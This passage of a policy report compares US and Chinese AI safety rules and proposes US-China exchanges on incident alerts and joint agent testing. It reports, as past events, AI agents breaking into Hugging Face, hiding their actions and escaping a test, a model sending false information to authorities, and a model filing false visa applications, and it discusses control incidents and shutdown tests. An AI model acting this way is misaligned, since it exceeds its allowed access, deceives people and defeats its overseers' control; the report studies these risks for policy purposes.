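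SB 53 probably does not cover the visa applications. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, and one is a model that deceives its developer, outside a test, to get around controls. A false visa application fits none of these descriptions.

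A week after the White House statement, federal agencies issued ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test agents. These offer a broader definition, in which a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break the limits its operator has set. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies want companies to share such incidents, and near misses, with CAISI and the NSA. The agencies also advise companies to cut agents off from most of the internet and to test shutdown mechanisms before restarting an agent.

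The visa applications would count under this definition if nobody had told the model to submit them. If an agent leaked customer data because an attacker hid an instruction in an email, the leak would not count, because the agencies treat an attacker's instruction as an instruction, as National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains. Chinese reporting rules would probably lead to the opposite result. They concern cybersecurity incidents, so a serious data leak would qualify, while false entries on a public form might not. The two countries' totals would therefore cover different events.

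#### Audits and staff

Under the accord, companies are to hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so at first each auditor may have only the company's own rules to work with. Matt Schruers, the lobbyist in the Washington debate, argued that lawmakers must first define what an audit should measure. Doug Fiefia, the Utah lawmaker, worried about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. The administration has not said how it will monitor the accord, according to the Associated Press.

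In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a developer. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match this. An embedded evaluator could watch a dangerous ability develop during training, which an annual auditor would miss. But the companies can still limit the evaluators' access or end the arrangement. Chinese law requires outside experts in the second review of ethically sensitive research, though they examine one project at a time.

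SB 53 also protects employees who report catastrophic dangers, but only if their job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. Large developers must give these employees an anonymous reporting channel. Others, such as an engineer who discovers a hidden test result by chance, may have to rely on general employment law. China's Cybersecurity Law lets anyone report conduct that endangers networks and requires officials to keep the person's identity confidential, but a model with dangerous abilities does not necessarily endanger a network.

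#### Fines and open weights

Fines are small in both countries. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million revenue threshold. The Chinese maximum of RMB 10 million is about 1.5 times as large. Chinese officials have a stronger power in practice, because they can keep a chatbot offline until they are satisfied with it.

The United States is more permissive than China on open weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration introduced a rule requiring export licences for the weights of the most capable closed models. The rule exempted published weights, and the Trump administration abandoned it that May. The federal government has concentrated on chips instead. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, including those that release open weights.

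The figure of 10^26 operations also appears in China's draft export controls. If ChinaTalk's cited estimate of Chinese training runs is right, no released Chinese model would meet the threshold in SB 53 or the FRONTIER Act. Those laws would then not apply to Kimi K3, for instance, even though anyone in California can download it.

### How the companies' frameworks score

Twelve companies, none of them Chinese, published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. Stelling and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI graded twelve such documents against 65 weighted criteria drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and the Canadian company Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%.

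Under this method, a company gains points for stating precisely in writing how much risk it will accept, which test result would trigger which safeguard, and who can stop a release. It gains nothing for careful work that it does not describe, and it can keep a high score even if it breaks its promises. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", which combines the best score any company achieved on each criterion. For example, if one company scored 80% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 0% and 60%, their averages would be 40% and 30%, but the peer ceiling would be 70%.

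| Part of the framework | What earns points | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | Looking for unknown dangers as well as known ones | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis | Measurable limits and thresholds | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment | Safeguards named in advance and checked later | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | Clear responsibility, audits and independent oversight | 20% | 75% |

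A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies can borrow from older industries, and narrowest in risk analysis, where even the best practice is weak. All the companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and most offered open research questions instead of the safeguards against loss of control needed to meet the criteria.

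Some of the weaknesses also appear in Chinese guidance. Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure risk against their competitors could all lower their standards together. The framework that Concordia AI and Z.AI staff wrote for open-weight models contains a similar comparison with what is already available. In February 2026 Anthropic, the highest scorer, gave up its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

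The best source of scores covering both countries is the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 index, which graded eight developers in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The other American companies, xAI and Meta, received a D, as did the Chinese developers Z.AI and DeepSeek. Alibaba, also Chinese, received a D−. The gap between the top three and the rest was therefore much larger than the gap between the other American companies and the Chinese ones.

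This index also gives credit for disclosure and self-governance. The institute cautioned in an earlier edition that both are less common in Chinese corporate culture, and that companies have less need to regulate themselves where the state already does. This caution is somewhat valid for content and labelling, but has little relevance to biological weapons or loss of control, because Chinese law does not take the place of self-regulation there.

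### "China regulates more than the United States"

China has a filing system for AI services offered to the public, as well as binding rules on labels, algorithms and AI companions. American companies don't need the federal government's permission to launch a chatbot.

The United States lacks a federal AI statute, but companies are subject to state AI laws and can face lawsuits under ordinary consumer and injury law. The technology lobby CCIA counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. The count is not a good measure of how strict they are, and CCIA has an interest in making the rules look burdensome.

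The claim holds for control over what reaches the public. For severe risks, it is wrong on several of the functions in the table, and mostly wrong on what developers must disclose about dangerous abilities. California requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report critical incidents and protect certain staff, and no Chinese rule imposes equivalent duties on frontier developers. The main exception is China's ethics reviews, where a committee can refuse a project before it starts, which California has no committee to do.

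### "US developers are more careful about severe risks"

The evidence in favour of US practice is strongest for a few companies. Claude and GPT models had the best safeguards in tests by Chinese organisations, and the leading American developers publish much more about their methods. They have also accepted delays that no law required. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns.

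But those delays followed serious failures. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's model sent false information to the police and the State Department. A careful company might have contained its agents better. Similar incidents may also happen in China without becoming public, since Chinese developers disclose few test results and incident reports go to the authorities. Judging companies by known incidents would penalize those that are most open about them.

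American developers also build the most capable models, so they need stronger precautions to reach the same level of safety. Nationality is a poor guide to how careful a developer is. Z.AI delayed publishing GLM-5.3 while partners tested it, and the company's grade in the December 2025 index matched those of xAI and Meta. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are more careful than Chinese developers in the sense that they have better safeguards against misuse and more detailed public commitments, but the evidence does not show that they are better at keeping autonomous agents under control.

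### "Regulation has slowed Chinese AI"

Regulation has delayed some Chinese products, especially in the first years of the filing system, and nobody knows how many start-ups never applied.

There is much less evidence that regulation has slowed the development of the models themselves. The generative AI measures exempt research and internal use, so a developer can train its next model while it waits for a filing number. Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind American ones in the 2026 tests, and the gap in cyber abilities narrowed while the rules were in force.

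A shortage of computing power is a more obvious cause of the remaining lag, which cannot be blamed entirely on Chinese regulation. By 11 May 2026 the US government had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 advanced chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped by then, according to Lau and colleagues. Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. In November, the US government also acted against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres.

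Estimates of the cost of regulation are also weak in the United States. CCIA claims that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that its economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the result depends almost entirely on his assumptions about adoption and productivity.

Launch dates would provide better evidence. A Chinese developer can offer a model abroad without a Chinese filing, so researchers could compare when the same model became available in Singapore and on the mainland. If the gap was long but shrank as the CAC sped up its reviews, that would suggest the filing system had caused the delay. The comparison would measure only the delay to mainland users, since the developer's engineers could have had the model all along.

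## Preparing a cooperative exchange between China and the United States

Neither China nor the United States requires a developer to stop using a model that proves too dangerous, so each government depends partly on the precautions that companies in the other country choose to take. This gives the two governments a reason to talk, and they have done so several times since 2024, but they have put little in writing.

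### Official talks since 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but issued no joint statement. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz.

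The current dialogue grew out of trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesperson as saying on 24 September that the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of economic and trade talks. The Geneva meeting came earlier, so this was the first only under the trade-talks arrangement. The Taiwanese United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent chaired the dialogue.

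During Xi's visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed on a dialogue on AI-related risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

Trade officials have direct access to both presidents. But they do not specialize in testing models, and they can trade progress on AI for concessions on tariffs or minerals. A laboratory that wants to compare tests should therefore not assume that the official dialogue will supply technical staff.

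On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that both sides had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

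Trump and Xi's agreement to keep humans in control of military AI goes further than the 2024 nuclear commitment, but its status is weaker. No written statement from the talks included it, according to *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. Xinhua's account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), says Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control but does not mention military operations. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. Neither government has explained this or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

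United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed 27 November for the next round of the AI dialogue. It is unclear whether that meeting took place or what it produced. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that, as of 17 November, public statements did not name the people who would staff the incident channel or explain what would happen after an alert. Anyone planning an exchange on incidents should first ask both governments whether the channel works.

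### What unofficial talks can add

Track II talks bring together scholars, former officials and company staff who do not formally represent their governments. Participants can discuss an idea that no official is ready to propose, and drop it without embarrassment if it fails.

Shanghai has become an important venue for such exchanges. The International Dialogues on AI Safety produced the Shanghai Consensus there in July 2025, and many of the same people return each summer for the World AI Conference. Elsewhere, Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has long met with American think tanks to discuss military AI, and the 2026 Munich workshop on AI crises covered a subject close to that of the new incident channel.

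These meetings readily produce lists of shared concerns but have done less to settle details, such as which technical measurement should count as crossing a red line. One reason is that scientists who already worry about catastrophic risks are the most likely to attend and sign. If participants included an engineer who runs a model's test environment and a lawyer who decides what a company may disclose, they would probably agree on less, but more of their agreement would hold up after they returned home.

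Organisers also have to limit requests to what the participants have the power to grant. The request Graylin heard most often was to remove Chinese companies from American restricted lists, which a university professor cannot do. The invitation should therefore state what the meeting can decide.

### Choose one purpose

An exchange can serve one of four main purposes, each with a different product:

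- Incident warning needs duty officers on both sides, a form for alerts and a rule on when to send one.
- Shared test methods lead to a set of tasks, a description of how to run them and comparable results.
- Joint research usually ends in a paper.
- Work on standards leads to common definitions or requirements, which each country then adopts through its own procedures.

Joint research and government talks should be separate programmes because they need different people and different legal clearance. Otherwise, a team that wants to publish a paper might have to wait for the two governments to agree on a hotline.

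Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin on 24 November that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. This fits Bessent's offer to exchange testing practices. Both countries have practices to compare, since China reviews public chatbots before launch and California makes large developers explain how they assess catastrophic risks.

If "release" means the public launch, the proposal has a serious gap because the talks would not cover models used only inside a company. They would exclude the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, which came from a company's own tests, and the Hangzhou company's hacking model while only its engineers use it. The agenda should therefore include the point at which a developer first gives a model tools and network access.

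### Match the counterparts

Institutions with similar names can have different powers. CnAISDA does not run tests itself, so CAISI would need a partner such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory for a joint test. The laboratory could compare results with CAISI but could not promise that the CAC would use them. TC260 could turn an agreed method into a Chinese standard but would still need a laboratory to try it out.

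The table suggests pairings for each purpose. None of them exists as an official arrangement.

| Purpose | American side | Chinese side | What to settle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident warning | A duty team at CAISI or a cybersecurity agency | CNCERT | Who may send an alert without higher approval |
| Shared test methods | CAISI or a private testing organisation | Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT | Whether both will name the models they test |
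| Joint research | University researchers | Researchers at Tsinghua, Peking or Fudan | Who clears the data and the paper |
| Standards | NIST, CAISI's parent agency | TC260's working group on AI safety | Whether the result is a shared definition or mutual acceptance of tests |

Paul Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff within existing AI safety institutions or new regulatory bodies could handle incident warnings (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). CAISI may lack the capacity, since its budget is small and it recently lost two directors. Handling an alert late at night requires someone who can interpret it and has the authority to escalate it.

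### Sort topics by benefit and by exposure

Bucknall and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, provide a way to choose a topic. They separate four risks of cooperating with a rival on technical safety:

- The work may advance dangerous abilities in general.
- It may help the rival catch up.
- It may expose sensitive information.
- It may give the rival a chance to cause harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

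They then compare these risks across four areas of safety research and find verification mechanisms and shared protocols promising. A verification mechanism is a way to check that the other side is keeping an agreement, such as a method for confirming that a data centre has not trained a model above an agreed size. A protocol is an agreed procedure, such as the steps for investigating an incident.

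Safety tests for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons are among the most sensitive to share. A good test has to identify the steps at which a weapon builder is most likely to get stuck, and a list of those steps with correct answers would help someone build a weapon. A rival government could also use it to learn what the other government's specialists know.

Applying those four risks to topics that have come up in the official and unofficial talks gives a rough order:

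| Topic | Shared benefit | What it could reveal | Suggested approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert forms and definitions of incidents | High | Very little | Start here |
| Reporting sample sizes and uncertainty | Moderate | Almost nothing | Start here |
| Tests of whether agents obey a stop command | High | Some details of safeguards | Use public models and harmless tasks |
| Verification of limits on training | High if the two sides agree on limits | Chip numbers and data centre designs | Begin with published designs |
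| Jailbreaks that work on current products | Moderate | A way to attack both countries' users | Share after developers repair the weakness |
| Offensive cyber tests | Moderate | Unrepaired flaws and attack methods | Test separately and compare only broad findings |
| Biological and chemical tests | High | Weapons knowledge | Discuss how to organise a test, but keep the questions secret |

These ratings are judgements and can change with a country's position. Verification is less attractive to a country that expects to break a limit. Sharing an attack method reveals little if the other country already knows about it, but the country sharing it cannot be sure of that.

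One drawback of the approach is that it favours topics that carry little risk partly because they concern the most dangerous models only indirectly. A common form for reporting uncertainty would not reveal whether either country has a model that can help build a weapon. But it would make later exchanges on harder subjects more reliable, and working on it together would show whether the partner meets deadlines and respects confidentiality.

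### Clear the law on both sides

US export regulations cover knowledge as well as goods, so giving controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in California can count as an export to China. The regulations generally do not cover published information or the results of basic research that the scientists intend to publish. A seminar on a published paper is therefore much simpler legally than one in which an American company demonstrates its unpublished test software.

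Organisers have to search the American restricted-party lists for every institution involved, including the employers of individual guests. A listing does not make conversation illegal, but if a listed institution such as the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence took part, the American side would need to check whether anything it handed over required a licence. Organisers also need to check test logs for sensitive personal data, because a separate Justice Department programme limits Chinese access to large collections of such data about Americans. Using invented data in the tests avoids this problem.

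On the Chinese side, a company must pass a CAC security assessment before it sends "important data" abroad. Chinese secrecy and counter-espionage laws are harder to apply because they cover unpublished material on national security, and an outsider often cannot tell what officials would include in that. A foreign partner should not ask a Chinese colleague for a draft policy or an internal test report, even casually. The Chinese institution should confirm in writing that it has cleared the material it brings.

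China's 2021 vulnerability rules can stop a joint cyber test halfway. Suppose an American and a Chinese researcher watch a model find a new flaw in a popular brand of router. The rules allow the Chinese researcher to tell the manufacturer, but not to share details of the unpublished flaw with a foreign organisation other than the manufacturer. If the router is Chinese, its maker must report the flaw to the industry ministry within two days. The American might not want a foreign government to learn of the flaw before a fix exists. The simplest solution is to test models only on flaws that the manufacturer has already fixed and made public.

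The registration duty in Announcement No. 48 is another reason to choose a model with published weights, since the proposed controls do not cover technology that is already public. The Chinese team should still check its testing tools before sharing them, because the draft would require a licence for software that finds vulnerabilities.

Companies face a further problem if the two countries' rules conflict. According to Sky News Arabia (2026), the State Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the US Trade Representative jointly warned before the G20 summit in December that companies could have assets seized under certain Chinese regulations for obeying American sanctions or export controls, and that China might prevent some managers and employees from entering or leaving. China's commerce ministry accused Washington of misrepresenting the business environment in China and pointed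 to America's own restrictions. An organiser can reduce any such risk by meeting online or in a third country such as Singapore.

### Agree on terms before conclusions

The two governments use different names for their dialogue. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), while Xinhua's announcement refers to artificial intelligence. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like his term. The Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, and said it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

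Many researchers use "superintelligence" for a future system far more capable than people. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, including models already on sale. This difference could affect what the talks cover. Depending on the meaning, an agreement to report "super intelligence incidents" could cover every serious failure by a chatbot company or none at all. A text that refers to "AI systems, including those the United States calls super intelligence" would avoid this ambiguity.

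The word *anquan* needs more care because it covers accidents, attacks and political stability. If the partners promised in a joint statement to share "AI *anquan* incidents", a Chinese official could count a chatbot's criticism of the Party as one. They can keep the word but list the events they mean, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission. They should then compare the English and Chinese versions line by line to avoid a mismatch like the one over thresholds in CnAISDA's launch document.

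Thresholds for an alert are the hardest terms to agree on, and the experts VOA interviewed had different views on where to set them. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks. She thinks news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

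This choice could determine whether an incident like the July intrusion requires an alert. Hundreds of agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and tried to hide what they had done. Triolo's trigger would require an alert because the agents entered a system in one of the two countries. A threshold based on serious harm might not, because the intrusion didn't close a hospital or shut down a power station. Yet other developers learned from it that agents could leave a test and work together, and knowing this might help prevent a worse incident.

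A lower threshold gives more warning but also produces more alerts, including embarrassing ones. One compromise would be to have two levels of notification. An urgent alert would go out when a system may be causing serious harm in the other country, or when its operator cannot stop it. A slower notice, perhaps within 30 days and without the company's name, would describe escapes and near misses that did not cross the border.

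### Both sides test the same public model

An American and a Chinese laboratory could check whether their tests of AI agents give comparable results by using an open-weight model from a third country, so that neither has to defend its own industry. Both would download the same version and verify that their copies match. The tasks would be harmless, such as sorting files in a simulated office and stopping when told to.

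Each laboratory writes 200 tasks to the same description and runs them with its own software. The model succeeds on 60% of the American tasks and 52% of the Chinese ones. A newspaper might conclude that the Chinese test is harder. To check, the laboratories calculate the standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would typically vary by chance:

standard error = √(0.60 × 0.40 / 200 + 0.52 × 0.48 / 200) ≈ 0.049

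The gap of 0.08 is about 1.6 standard errors, below the 1.96 researchers usually require to call a difference statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to +18 percentage points, so the results are compatible with no difference between the tests or a large one.

With 294 tasks on each side, the same percentages would just reach the conventional limit for statistical significance. But the observed gap will vary, so if the true rates are 60% and 52%, a study of that size has only an even chance of finding a significant difference. That chance is roughly 37% with the original 200 tasks each, and the laboratories need about 600 each to raise it to 80%.

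#### Using the same tasks

A paired design can achieve more with fewer tasks. Both laboratories run the same 200 tasks, each with its own software, and compare the results task by task. Tasks on which they agree carry no information about the difference. Suppose the results are as follows:

| | Succeeds in Chinese set-up | Fails in Chinese set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in American set-up | 92 tasks | 28 tasks |
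| Fails in American set-up | 12 tasks | 68 tasks |

The success rates are still 60% and 52%, but the laboratories disagree on only 40 tasks. If the set-ups were equally demanding, those 40 should divide about evenly. They divide 28 to 12 instead:

(28 − 12) / √(28 + 12) ≈ 2.5 standard errors

That is good evidence of a difference. The advantage depends on how often the laboratories' results agree. If success in one set-up were independent of success in the other, the laboratories would disagree on about 100 of the 200 tasks, and the difference would again be 1.6 standard errors.

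Models' answers also vary between runs, so each laboratory should repeat every task several times and compare the averages for each task. Five runs of 200 tasks must not count as 1,000 separate tasks, because the repetitions measure how consistently the model handles those 200 and do not add new kinds of task.

#### Finding the cause

A significant gap shows that the set-ups differ but not why. One may give the agent 30 minutes and the other ten, or one may accept a partly finished task. The laboratories can find out by exchanging software, so that each runs both set-ups. In this imaginary result, the software explains nearly all of the gap:

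| | American software | Chinese software |
|---|---|---|
| American laboratory | 60% | 53% |
| Chinese laboratory | 59% | 52% |

If the American laboratory had scored 60% with both and the Chinese laboratory had scored 52% with both, the cause would more likely be the computers, the model's settings or the staff. The two laboratories could then change one setting at a time until their results matched.

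Zhou Bowen's idea that countries might recognise each other's tests needs even stronger evidence. The laboratories have to decide in advance how much disagreement they can accept. Finding no significant difference is not enough, because a very small study would usually find none. If they used separate sets of tasks, they would need about 1,700 tasks each to have an 80% chance of showing that two equally demanding set-ups agree to within five points. Even then, agreement on office tasks would not mean that their biology tests agree.

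### Fix publication and follow-up in advance

The laboratories should settle what they will publish before they see any results. Otherwise, a team whose country does badly has a reason to delay the paper. A short written plan can list the model version, the tasks, the number of runs and the main comparison. It can also set a date on which either side may publish its own results if the two cannot agree on a joint text.

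If some tasks must stay secret so that developers cannot train on them, each laboratory can send the other a digital fingerprint of its task files at the start. This short code is calculated from the files and changes if anyone edits even one character. An independent reviewer who later receives the tasks can recalculate the code and confirm that nobody changed the tasks after seeing the results.

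The plan should also let each side remove dangerous details but not unwelcome findings. For example, a reviewer could delete the commands an agent used in an attack but not the sentence reporting that the attack worked. CAISI would find this difficult because it has stopped publishing its findings on models, and CAICT because it usually withholds the models' names.

Each side should name a person to answer questions after the meeting, and both should set the date of the next task before the first one ends. Repeating the test on a newer model six months later would be useful in itself and would show whether the arrangement still works.

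### How exchanges fail

Most failures give some warning. The table lists five, with a sign to look for and a safeguard.

| Failure | Early sign | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous abilities leak | A partner asks for attack code or full logs that the agreed purpose does not need | Public models, harmless tasks and one person on each side who clears material before it leaves |
| Talks serve only for show | The press release is ready before the agenda, and no technical staff attend | One written product with a deadline, agreed before any announcement |
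| Nobody has authority to act | Delegates promise to "report back" on every question | A written mandate and direct contact with the body that can decide |
| Politics interrupts the work | New tariffs or listings, late visas, postponed meetings | Tasks that each side can finish alone, and an alert contact that does not depend on the meeting schedule |
| One side hides incidents | The other learns of an incident from the press | A minimum notice that leaves out company names, with regular practice alerts |

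Political interruption is the easiest of these to foresee. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. In late November Washington announced plans for new tariffs, including a 20% rate for China, and Beijing reserved the right to respond (Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), a republished VOA report). Since the AI dialogue runs under the trade talks, both could end if the truce collapses. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead three days after the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions, which is some evidence of resilience. A cautious organiser would still finish the first joint product before the truce expires or plan for it to survive without official support.

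Hidden incidents may damage trust more than any other failure. Triolo told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The binding reporting rules in both countries cover only some of the ways an AI system can go wrong, and a government cannot pass on warnings it never received from its own companies. Triolo also thinks the channel's survival will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

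The partners can test the channel with a practice alert, which takes little effort. Each side sends a fictional report at an agreed time, and the other has to confirm receipt, ask one sensible question and name the person who would act. If a reply takes three days, the partners find out before a real AI agent escapes human control.

### The case against cooperating

The main American objection is that cooperation could help China catch up, because an American expert who explains how to test a model well also teaches a rival how to build a better one. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says China is behind but near enough to believe it can close the gap, which makes any cooperation harder. He thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship can support. Bessent argued after Shenzhen that the best defence against "dangerous"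 Chinese models is for American laboratories to keep their lead (The Straits Times).

That danger is real for some topics. Developers use tests to find and repair a model's weaknesses, and difficult tasks for autonomous agents are useful training material. The danger is much smaller for an alert form or a method of calculating uncertainty. The objection therefore justifies excluding certain topics, but not refusing every exchange. McGuire himself accepts that dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

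Chinese officials also have reasons for caution. The United States is restricting Chinese developers' access to chips while asking for frank discussion of those developers' weaknesses. When CAISI published its results on DeepSeek in 2025, the US commerce secretary used them to announce American dominance. A Chinese laboratory could reasonably fear that US officials would use the results of a joint test in the same way. Testing a model from a third country and agreeing in advance on the text to be published would address much of that concern.

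Human rights advocates could object that a joint statement on *anquan* would legitimize censorship. This risk is greatest if an American institution endorses a whole Chinese framework to get agreement on a few parts of it. The partners can reduce the risk by naming specific dangers, such as agents that resist shutdown, and stating that their agreement covers nothing else. For an agreement this narrow, the American side may have to accept a less impressive document.

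Another objection is that talks can substitute for rules. Trump told the APEC summit in Shenzhen that he opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI, and his government can point to the dialogue as evidence that it takes the risks seriously. Beijing can do the same while its developers have no binding duties on frontier risks. I see no easy way to design an exchange that solves this problem, because even a well-run meeting does not oblige either government to legislate.

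The main argument for going ahead is that neither country can contain some AI risks alone. An agent that escapes from a test in one country can attack a hospital in the other, and the hospital's engineers would benefit from knowing what the agent is. No one has yet found an AI equivalent of the nuclear safety technology in Sheehan's Cold War example, but a warning channel can work without one. The channel does require domestic reporting duties, an agreed threshold and staff with authority to use it, and neither government has publicly shown that it has all of these.
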